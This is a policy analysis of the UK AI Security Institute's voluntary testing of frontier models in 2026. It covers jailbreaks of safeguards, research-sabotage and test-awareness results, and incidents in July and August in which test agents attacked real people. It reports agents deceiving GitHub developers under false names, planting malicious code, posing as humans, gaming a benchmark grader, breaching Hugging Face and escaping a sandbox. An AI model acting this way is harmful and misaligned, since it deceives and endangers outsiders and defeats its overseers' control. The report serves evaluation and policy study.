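At Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments including those of the United States and China declared that developers of frontier AI had a particularly strong responsibility for its safety. No company signed that declaration. A separate statement from the summit's chair recorded the companies' agreement to co-operate on testing, but it set no deadlines and did not specify which models a company had to submit or to whom.

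In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the more specific Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company undertook to assess a frontier model's risks before release, define a level of severe risk it would not accept, and hold the model back if it could not keep the risk below that level. It also had to publish a framework explaining how it would do this. But the company chooses the level and judges whether a model exceeds it. It need only take account of outside testing, by independent testers or its home government, "as appropriate". OpenAI and Anthropic are American, so either could honour the Seoul commitments in full without sending a model to AISI.

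Ritchie wants the government to enforce the Seoul commitments that companies signed. He thinks they could largely serve as the basis for a law, because the companies have already agreed to test their models before release and to tell governments how they did it. Enforcing the text as written would make companies test their models, but Parliament would have to add a duty to let AISI test them.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had access to models before the Seoul text existed. It reported on 5 February 2024, three months before the summit, that it had begun pre-deployment testing. That April it agreed to test models jointly with its American counterpart, and late that year the two published joint evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. AISI's dealings with each company therefore matter most. AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "ongoing voluntary collaborations".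 It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft on evaluating high-risk capabilities, testing safeguards and studying how society can withstand AI risks.

AISI's summaries of these arrangements list subjects for joint work but don't cover how early a company must hand over a model, how long AISI may test it, or what happens if the company wants to launch before AISI has finished. The tests are a better guide to what the companies allow.

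### Which version of a model AISI gets

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, has filters that block dangerous requests in areas such as hacking and biology. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant filters lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners.

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's show that AISI worked on several model versions, including checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at a particular point in its development.

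| What AISI tested | Version it received | State of the work at release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5's hacking ability | A checkpoint representative of the launch model, and one that refused fewer hacking requests | Results reported |
| GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards | A version in which AISI found a flaw; the version provided for checking the fixes had a configuration problem | Final configuration not verified |
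| Mythos 5's hacking ability | Early checkpoints | Results reported |
| Mythos 5's willingness to sabotage research | A pre-release checkpoint | Results reported |
| Fable 5's cyber safeguards | The final launch version | Testing still under way |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) asks for unusual versions of models because testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. AISI says that, as a "trusted testing partner", it can switch off developers' cyber classifiers to measure a model's underlying ability. It may also connect the model to the open internet, since a human attacker would have internet access too. Both conditions applied in July, when agents being tested attacked real people. For the sabotage tests on Mythos 5, Anthropic gave AISI the model's full reasoning and a non-public connection that showed the probabilities the model assigned to certain words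 in its output.

This depth of access is the best argument for Narayan's preference for co-operation over compulsion. A company that resented a legal duty to submit its models could hand over the public version, with its filters still on, and claim to have complied. A carefully written law could demand more, but its drafters would have to specify in advance what testers need, which changes with each generation of models.

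The published findings on these models do not include the date AISI first received them, so it is hard to say how long the whole process takes. The versions tested suggest that AISI can start measuring hacking ability on an early checkpoint, while the developer is still working on the model, but has to wait until the safeguards are finished, usually shortly before launch, to test them properly.

### Hacking ability

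AISI measures hacking with short, self-contained tasks and with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must chain many steps together. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of AISI's expert-level short tasks at least once in five attempts, compared with 71.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was the strongest model AISI had tested on these tasks, but its lead was uncertain because the margins of error were about 13 and 20 points. One range imitates a company network and requires a 32-step attack that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while GPT-5.4 had never completed it.

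Mythos 5 did better on AISI's company network, "The Last Ones", finishing it in six of ten attempts. AISI also tried it on "Doing Life", a similar network with some basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine. No model had completed "Doing Life", but Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other. On a simulated industrial control system, it passed two of seven milestones, whereas Mythos Preview, an older Anthropic model, had completed the whole test in three of ten attempts.

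AISI concluded that Mythos 5 could attack a small company's network if security was weak and the model already had a way in. It thought GPT-5.5 might be able to do the same. AISI gives good reasons for its caution. Its test networks are small, and although the system records detections, no one acts on them. A real company with a competent security team would be harder to attack.

Tests can also understate what a model can do. The AI Security Institute (AISI) limited how much text each model could process per attempt, and GPT-5.5 was still improving when it reached the limit, so an attacker who let it run longer might get more out of it. Cheating by models also complicates the results. In July 2026, AISI reported finding it in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

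### Biological and chemical weapons

Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee in July that AISI examines the risk of AI helping to make biological and chemical weapons. Neither system card has a section on such tests by AISI. OpenAI's card does include biological tests of GPT-5.5 by AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by SecureBio, another outside tester. Anthropic relied on its own staff and on panels of outside experts.

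AISI may have tested the models and kept the results private, which would be sensible for findings about weapons, but the public cannot tell whether it did. An outside opinion on Mythos 5 would have been especially useful. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of its threshold for helping experts to create novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than with earlier models. In one exercise, teams of one biologist and one AI specialist used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams whose biologist was a generalist beat all three teams that had an expert in plant disease.

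### Loss of control

AISI's tests for loss of control examine how a model tends to behave. AISI gave Mythos 5 the role of a research agent inside an AI company and watched for attempts to compromise safety research. The model made none on its own. AISI then gave it transcripts in which an agent had already begun sabotaging the research. Mythos 5 continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for each of two other Claude models. When it continued and the transcript included the agent's reasoning, Mythos 5's own reasoning did not match its actions 69% of the time, which AISI regards as covert behaviour.

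AISI was unsure what this meant for ordinary use, since a model may never encounter half-finished sabotage outside a test, but it thought the increase was noteworthy. A model that continues bad behaviour is harder to stop once something has gone wrong, whatever the cause.

A more basic problem was that Mythos 5 may have behaved well because it recognised the test, although it almost never mentioned that possibility. When shown pairs of real and imitation material, it correctly identified which was which 84% of the time, more often than the earlier models. AISI acknowledged this problem and noted that it had looked only at research sabotage. The test was therefore little help in predicting how Mythos 5's agents would behave later that summer, when AISI gave them a hacking task and open internet access.

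### The exchange of 8 July, checked against the system cards

AISI also tests safeguards by trying to break them. Charlie Maynard based his criticisms at the July hearing on these tests, and most of the details he gave match the system cards.

He was right about GPT-5.5. AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single technique that got the model to answer every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. It also worked in longer sessions where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the configuration problem kept AISI from checking them, and OpenAI released the model anyway. OpenAI reports that the final safeguards blocked all the serious, verified jailbreaks that its other outside testers had found. This is some reassurance, but the card does not report a successful retest against AISI's jailbreak.

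Maynard was partly right about the Claude models. AISI got past Fable 5's cyber safeguards within a few hours for single questions about subjects such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After roughly two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row, but could not reliably get it through a whole long task. Maynard's phrase about interim results and a compressed window comes from this testing, which was still under way when Anthropic released the model. AISI warned against reading much into how quickly it got past the safeguards, since it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

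But that description covers only Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Maynard applied it to Mythos 5 as well, whose hacking and sabotage results carry no such warning. He had also wrongly told the minister that AISI was "not testing any of these models" because it had no statutory authority.

Narayan replied to the Business and Trade Committee that the evaluations were "present in the safety cards". He had a fair case on abilities but did not answer the point about safeguards, because the cards he cited describe AISI's difficulties. He also said that Britain gets "a first look at the models well before deployment". This may well be true of the early checkpoints of Mythos 5, but it is hard to reconcile with Fable 5's safeguards, on which AISI had reported only a few days' work by the time of release.

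The tests AISI had too little time for were arguably the most important for the public, because anyone could try to get past the filters on Fable 5, while few people could use Mythos 5 with its filters lifted. More time would help only if the testing period began once the developer had finished the safeguards. If AISI had been guaranteed a month with an early checkpoint, it would still have had only two or three days to test the finished safeguards.

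### Who sees the results

The developer sees AISI's findings first and can act on them before release. Narayan told the July hearing that AISI also shares what it learns with the national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

Narayan told MPs and peers in February that AISI "often speaks to" Ofcom, the communications regulator, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Ritchie writes that companies trust AISI not to give their confidential information to regulators such as Ofcom. The two accounts are compatible if AISI shares general lessons with Ofcom but withholds companies' confidential information.

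The public learns about the tests mainly from system cards, which companies write and publish when they release a model. Outsiders can therefore object only once the model is available. Anthropic quotes AISI's conclusions in its cards, while OpenAI summarises them.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes some reports itself, including ones on GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. In the Mythos Preview report, it advised organisations on protecting themselves and admitted that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. Results from "Doing Life", which includes antivirus software, appeared soon afterwards.

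### Staff and money

The AI Security Institute says its funding is £66 million a year. It has more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 in May 2024. In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million for the institute in the budget, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

Many of the staff come from the industry whose products they test. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. Between them, the chief scientist and the research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. This experience helps explain why companies take AISI seriously. Staff might also go easy on former colleagues, though there was no sign of that in the GPT-5.5 test. In October Narayan called the institute "a brilliant part of the British state" and, in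 the same speech, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

### What the tests have changed

The clearest achievement in these cases is AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5. AISI found a serious flaw before release, and OpenAI changed its safeguards as a result. It is unclear whether the changes worked, given the failed check.

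AISI's main contribution to testing Fable 5 was to find weaknesses in its safeguards that most other testers had not. Anthropic had offered outside hackers rewards for breaking the safeguards, and about 2,000 attempts on Fable 5 itself all failed. Another partner, which Anthropic does not name, tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and got no harmful answers to single questions. AISI got some within hours. The hackers were at a disadvantage because they lacked the direct access that would have let them automate their attacks. Even so, if Anthropic had relied only on their results, it would have been overconfident in the safeguards at launch. Anthropic knew of the flaw at release and said it would keep improving the system and working with AISI, but no fix was reported.

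The AI Security Institute (AISI) has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. It has also found that safeguards are getting stronger in at least some areas. Of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of request. AISI probably deserves some credit for this, but the figure doesn't show how much, because companies have their own reasons to stop people misusing their products.

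Some of AISI's influence comes through its methods. In February 2026 it published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated way of attacking the best-defended models. Trajectory Labs, one of the firms that tested for Anthropic, spent about five days trying it on safeguards very similar to Fable 5's and found no universal jailbreak. AISI has also begun attacking the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI internally, which extends its work to internal deployment, something a test just before release would largely miss.

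### Where AISI's influence ends

After AISI reports its findings, the company decides whether to release the model. At OpenAI, an internal safety advisory group concluded that GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards reduced the risks sufficiently. At Anthropic, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement on risk, and outside testers' findings "contribute" to decisions about launch. AISI has no vote in either process. It could not delay Fable 5 until it had finished testing, or require OpenAI to provide a working copy of GPT-5.5's final safeguards before releasing the model.

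AISI also cannot make a company submit a model. This became clear in September, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, as reported in eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The relationship is awkward because AISI is most useful when it finds embarrassing faults, but companies are free to stop submitting models. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder.

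Other public bodies cannot easily step in either. At the February hearing of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, Baroness Chakrabarti asked Narayan which British regulators could block an AI system if they found significant risks in its design. He could cite only the rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which set conditions for letting software make decisions about people. He said most regulators check compliance after release. She suggested that Britain had no real equivalent for AI of the prior approval that medicines need. Narayan replied that AI was more like the internet than a medicine, and that AISI's early look, combined with enforcement afterwards, was "an appropriate starting position".

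## The test incidents of July and August 2026

The "early look" that Narayan praised had given little warning of how Mythos 5 would behave in late July. AISI was then running the model alongside six others to compare two versions of "Doing Life", the simulated company network with basic defences. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to trusted partners almost seven weeks earlier, so for that model, at least, the test that went wrong was not pre-deployment testing.

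### How agents in a simulated network reached real people

In each run, the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave an agent a virtual machine with hacking tools, a network to break into, and a hidden piece of data (the "flag") to find on that network. The agents worked without anyone approving their steps. AISI gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It ran the challenge 122 times and later counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs, all between 25 and 28 July.

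The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. Mythos 5 had found no way into the simulated network, so it searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for words connected with the fictional setting. Gooding explains in *UK Cyber Test*, an article for the software security company Socket, that chance matches led it to two developers unconnected to AISI. The agent decided they were part of the exercise and tried to slip malicious code into their software, expecting a machine in the simulated network to install it. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack because it goes through software that the target depends on.

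The agent disguised the code as a bug fix, wrote to the developers under false names, and hid instructions where AI coding assistants might follow them. A suspicious GitHub user opened the code in an isolated environment and warned publicly that it was malware. The agent then edited its earlier posts, claimed the malicious part was left over from development, and had a second fake user vouch for it. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which it planned to delay the second user's comment "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The developer in charge of the project rejected the code.

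AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though this was partly due to luck. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, early versions of the code could have compromised anyone who ran them, but the last version relied on an address inside the range and would have failed elsewhere. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success "was narrow".

In another run, Mythos 5 created 145 code repositories on GitHub, and code from them ran in at least 53 of GitHub's own containers, which GitHub designs to handle untrusted code. The agent also left a login credential in public view. Agents in other runs found it, took over the account, and used a shared repository as a message board, although AISI had meant the runs to be separate. When GitHub suspended the account, Mythos 5 appealed the suspension while posing as a human.

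GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that picked up the credential. According to OpenAI's description in Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, Sol took two unsanctioned actions. It first used the credential, and then tried to hide its hacking with a public tunnelling service. CRN's *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* reports that OpenAI indicated neither action involved social engineering, the manipulation of people.

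AISI noticed only on the fourth day, when its security team saw traffic leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff shut down every run within an hour, then reviewed all 122 runs, containing 212,840 messages.

### How the two models compare

Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took all 19 unsanctioned actions. Sol's two actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs with unsanctioned actions must be Mythos 5's. Such actions therefore occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). The remaining 44 runs, by five models that AISI did not name, contained none.

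If the two models were equally prone to this and every run were independent, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in fifty. But the runs were not independent, because Sol's run used an account that a Mythos 5 agent had left open. Without that account, Sol's count might have been zero. Some of the nine Mythos 5 runs may be linked in the same way. Mythos 5 was very probably the worse of the two, but these numbers do not establish that it was seven times worse.

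The rates also depend on AISI's conditions. The filters were off, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions had ruled out the intended way in. AISI said it could not tell how likely the behaviour was under other conditions.

### Why it happened

AISI gave several causes. The task was hard, and the agent was persistent. In a number of runs, the instructions also wrongly placed the intended entry point out of bounds, so the agent concluded that it could succeed only by going beyond the task. Gooding reports that both of the most serious Mythos 5 runs had this error. AISI pointed out that the error can't be the whole explanation, because the agent also went outside the range in some runs with correct instructions.

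AISI also blamed itself for the open internet access. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It had some warning, because in April it had described how an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators despite the engineers' countermeasures.

Outside critics attributed the incidents more to the test set-up than to the models. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when AISI had combined open internet access with disabled filters. The security expert Bruce Schneier read the instructions AISI had published and concluded that the models had not broken any rules. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), he wrote that "they found loopholes in the rules", like a genie granting a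 wish too literally. The instructions listed which networks the agents could attack, but they did not forbid deceiving people or say how the agents could use the public internet.

AISI's own follow-up gives Schneier's view some support. Järviniemi and colleagues resumed the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, in a simulation with no internet access. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its transcript with a summary, and they rewrote that summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only 3 of 25 samples.

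An explicit ban therefore made a large difference, and a sentence forbidding contact with outsiders might have prevented most of what happened in July. But the ban did not work every time, and much less explicit evidence should have been enough to stop the model. When asked after about four additions, the model more often than not answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, yet it kept attacking when it resumed the task.

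Mythos 5's excuses were poor. It often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers' projects contain one too. It sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument across the models they questioned, all in favour of the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning", and think the motive was probably just to finish the task.

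Mistakes could also build on each other. In the live run, the agent described real people as "personas" in its summaries and later treated that early misreading as background. The investigators removed that wording before their experiments, and it is more troubling that the attacks continued without it.

### Changes at AISI and the outside review

AISI already limited network access in its other evaluations. After the incident, it decided that someone must justify internet access for each test, and it added checks that an agent can solve the task in the intended way. These checks should help even if containment fails again, because an agent that can solve the task as intended has less reason to look for another way.

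AISI also arranged an independent review by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents. In August, AISI and METR were still settling the review's scope. By the time Järviniemi and colleagues published their investigation, AISI was sharing transcripts and access with METR. The published investigation was less independent than METR's review, because AISI was investigating its own incident and worked closely with Anthropic, which made the model.

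### Better training, or better at noticing tests

Anthropic's newer models behave much better in simulations of these incidents. Anthropic and AISI differ over how much credit training deserves.

In its September assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic (2026) recreated the situation in which Mythos 5 had gone wrong. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that what it calls biased reasoning had declined across its released models. It suggested that changes to training were responsible. Some experimental evidence supported this, as adding more exercises designed to teach good behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training.

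In October, AISI reported results from 100 simulated hacking challenges with eight models. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
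| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 look far safer here, but they were also much more likely to raise the possibility that someone was testing their behaviour, which Mythos 5 did in 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore said they could not be confident that the improvement came from alignment, meaning better behaviour in general.

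A model may also attack more often if it thinks its whole environment is fake, because it expects no real victim. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

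The same models also scored very differently in the two simulations. Opus 5 acted harmfully about 30% of the time in Anthropic's and 1% of the time in AISI's, so neither figure reliably predicts how it behaves outside tests. Anthropic's training experiment is better evidence than a falling score, because Anthropic changed one thing and measured the result. But it measured biased reasoning, and the rate of attacks may not change with that. Training probably helped, but by an unknown amount.

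They also differ on where the bad reasoning came from. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. Anthropic looked for this in its training records and found examples of biased reasoning. These did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training was not directly encouraging them. Anthropic had much better access to the evidence than AISI, which acknowledged that its explanation was indirect, but Anthropic found no definite cause.

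### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The OpenAI incident was much larger, and it began two months before the attack. In *Deviant Machines* (2026), Lemieux and Abouzeid, two researchers at Georgetown University, reconstruct it from reports by OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face. On 12 May an agent in training left a note in an internal software repository, asking other agents for a missing file. Agents then used the repository to communicate, and from 26 May they used a flaw in it to reach the internet.

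OpenAI staff saw problematic behaviour in late May, but nobody escalated it adequately. On 4 July the activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the repository, which erased the messages. Four days later, agents working on a hacking benchmark set up the message board again. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, using exposed login credentials. By 12 July they had the equivalent of administrator access to several groups of its servers.

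Hugging Face's security system detected signs of the attack but did not alert the staff on call. The company disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day.

Investigators disagree about why the agents joined the attack. Hugging Face thinks they were looking for the benchmark's answers. METR found that most were curious about how the scoring worked and hoped to trick it. OpenAI reports that most already had the right answer but mistakenly believed the grader also checked for a particular method. Some agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical, while others noted that it was out of scope but joined anyway.

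The main attacker was an internal research model. OpenAI had run the benchmark without the safeguards it applies to its products and without monitoring the agents' reasoning. It says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic's four incidents happened because a configuration error left the models connected to the internet during tests. The outside company that built the tests had told the models that they had no internet access. Anthropic regularly runs such tests before it releases a model.

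In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. Anthropic thinks this may have been luck, because the model usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran it from the same point.

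The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic missed it in its first search of about 141,000 transcripts and found it in August while collecting material for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but most of those transcripts came from tasks where an agent had no chance to attack an outsider. AISI's 122 runs are better evidence of how often agents do this when they have the opportunity and no permitted way to finish the task.

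Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief, and admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on what the model wrote. In August, the public and ministers still had Anthropic's preliminary account.

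Anthropic tested new software that reads a model's reasoning after the event and looks for reckless behaviour. The software missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classed the incident as harmless based on the model's claims about a simulation. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the company's own incidents, where the internet access was accidental, from AISI's, where it was deliberate.

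In August, Meta disclosed an incident involving an outside company's hacking test of its model Muse Spark 1.1. In September, Google said that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. Järviniemi and colleagues cite both as evidence that the problem extends beyond one developer.

### The Information Commissioner

In August the Information Commissioner's Office said it was monitoring developments. The Opus 4.7 case falls most obviously within its remit, because a model copied people's data in bulk. Whether British law applied would depend on whose data it was and which companies held it. The office could in principle also question AISI, whose agent had collected two developers' email addresses and written to them under false names. Neither inquiry would address the larger question of why an agent was able to attack strangers.

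### Do the incidents show that testing must continue?

AISI and OpenAI both took this view in August, and there is a good argument for it. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no sign of misbehaviour this severe. AISI's discovery led to a method for testing other models. In September, that method showed that GPT-6 Astra attempted these attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Without outside testing, the companies would have had less reason to look for such behaviour.

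AISI, a government body with nothing to sell, disclosed a failure of its own security, and GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off how powerful the new models were, but AISI's case is hard to reconcile with that suspicion.

The incident does less to justify the testing AISI was doing at the time. The exercise was designed to measure hacking ability, and AISI learned about the deception because its security team noticed strange traffic. The October simulations then produced the same kind of behaviour in most Mythos 5 runs without endangering anybody, so AISI could have learned much of this without exposing two unsuspecting developers to an attack.

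AISI could not have learned all of this from a simulation. The real incident showed that the agent would deceive a real person, which a simulation always leaves in some doubt. As models get better at recognising simulations, evaluators will be tempted to make tests more realistic, and the easiest way to do that is to connect them to the real internet. AISI plans to control network access finely enough to keep some realism, for example by still letting agents download tools. Anthropic responded to AISI's incident by asking for a broader conversation about "how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents", as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

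The incidents also give little support to the idea that a test before release can settle whether a model is safe. AISI had tested Mythos 5 for sabotage before its release, and the model had started none on its own. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, had already drawn a similar lesson from an earlier Anthropic model. Its paper *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that pre-deployment evaluation cannot be the centre of control, and that control has to rely more on staged release, live monitoring and incident handling. The July cases fit that argument well, although they happened in tests and reveal little about how released models behave with their safeguards on.

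### Do they show that voluntary oversight is too weak?

The strongest evidence for this concerns disclosure. OpenAI saw warning signs in late May, but the public heard about the agents only in July, after a victim had come forward. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for seven months, even by Anthropic. The companies then decided how widely to search, what to publish and how to describe it. Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that the known cases cannot show how common such behaviour is, because they include only incidents that somebody noticed and chose to disclose. Several proposals for a British law include a legal duty to report incidents, which would help with disclosure but not with detection.

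The voluntary system did produce disclosures, some of them quickly. OpenAI publicly reported the break-in a day after tracing it to its agents. AISI announced its own incident within a week, though it had no commercial reputation to protect.

AISI's part in this also complicates the argument for compulsion. AISI itself chose to give its agents open internet access, and no company had refused it anything. If Parliament had made AISI a statutory body in 2024, with full power to demand models, AISI could still have run the same test with the same result.

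| Incident | Setting | How agents got online | How it came to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Training and tests inside the company | A flaw in an internal software repository | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in; OpenAI traced it to its own agents |
| Anthropic's four cases | Tests built by an outside company | A configuration error | Searches of old transcripts |
| AISI | Government test of a model already with trusted partners | AISI allowed it | A security alert on the fourth day |

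A duty to submit models before release might never have applied to the OpenAI model that was the main attacker, which was an internal research model, or to the internal model in Anthropic's third case. Even where a model was heading for release, the harm came from testing it, so the duty would have taken effect too late or caused the exposure it was meant to prevent.

A requirement to isolate test environments and check the isolation before each run would have covered the Anthropic cases. A requirement to monitor agents in real time whenever the usual filters are off would probably have caught OpenAI's and AISI's agents sooner. To cover all of these cases, such rules would have to apply to internal deployment and to tests by contractors and the government.

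The incidents therefore show a gap in voluntary oversight, but mostly in an area that voluntary testing never tried to cover. They are much weaker evidence for compulsory pre-deployment testing, the remedy most often proposed in Britain. Without rules on containment, compulsory testing would mean running powerful agents with their filters off more often.

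## September 2026: new models withheld from British testers

On 1 September 2026, four weeks after the Reuters interview, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. Narayan had never said what would count as a failure of voluntary testing, but he had defended the system by pointing to AISI's access, so the release raised the question of whether the system was failing. The decision was probably not Anthropic's alone. Later that month, the White House was reported to have asked American companies to let US agencies test their models first.

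### The release of Mythos 5.1

As in June, Anthropic released one model in two forms, which have identical weights according to its system card. Fable 5.1 went on general release, while direct access to Mythos 5.1, which has looser filters, was limited to vetted people and organisations.

Accounts differ on which outsiders had access. Kelly reported that access was limited to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber security partnership. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) described two vetting schemes, one for security professionals and one for life scientists. According to the system card, the security scheme would relax the hacking filters only "in the near future", so the version with relaxed filters, which AISI would most have wanted to test, may have reached few outsiders at first.

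Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations", and that it was working with the US government to give more partners access, including international ones. This suggests that AISI was excluded because it was foreign, not because of a dispute with the company. The statement doesn't make clear whether the US government had forbidden Anthropic to share the model with AISI or only asked it not to. Fable 5.1, the other model in the release, was not restricted to American organisations, so if AISI didn't get early access to that either, there must have been another reason.

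Kelly and Jones both describe this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out, though it was not the first time a developer had done so. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that in 2024 the Commons science committee found that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-deployment testing. The MPs considered this a breach of what companies had agreed at Bletchley and asked the next government to name the developers responsible.

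Other outsiders tested the new model. The Financial Times, which broke the story, reported that Anthropic had given access to American bodies similar to AISI. METR (2026), which was also reviewing AISI's July incident, had ten business days with the model before release and could see its reasoning. But METR was assessing how well the model could do AI research, and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR's review was useful, but it was no substitute for a government team spending days trying to break the model's safeguards.

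AISI would have had plenty to examine in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic considered it better at hacking than any model it had previously released. Because of the summer's incidents, Anthropic had also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". During outside testing, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated as low-severity. It was also among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these findings, but it ran most of the evaluations itself.

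If Anthropic had handed over Mythos 5.1 in August, AISI would probably have had to skip the most dangerous hacking tests, because its highest-risk cyber evaluations were still on hold after the July incident. It could presumably still have attacked the filters and repeated the sabotage tests it ran on Mythos 5. The pause may also have made Anthropic hesitate, since an earlier Mythos model had attacked strangers from inside AISI's systems, but that is speculation.

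### How the government responded

The public learned of the decision from a newspaper about a week after the release. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", but did not explain why AISI had not received the model. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged to the BIST Committee that AISI had lacked access to it.

In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter of 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete that the committee had asked in July to meet AISI and that the request had not been confirmed for almost two months. AISI had then proposed a date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. Byrne wanted the meeting for an inquiry into AI and the workforce and did not mention Mythos 5.1. But with delays like this, the committee is unlikely to notice quickly when a company stops submitting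 its models.

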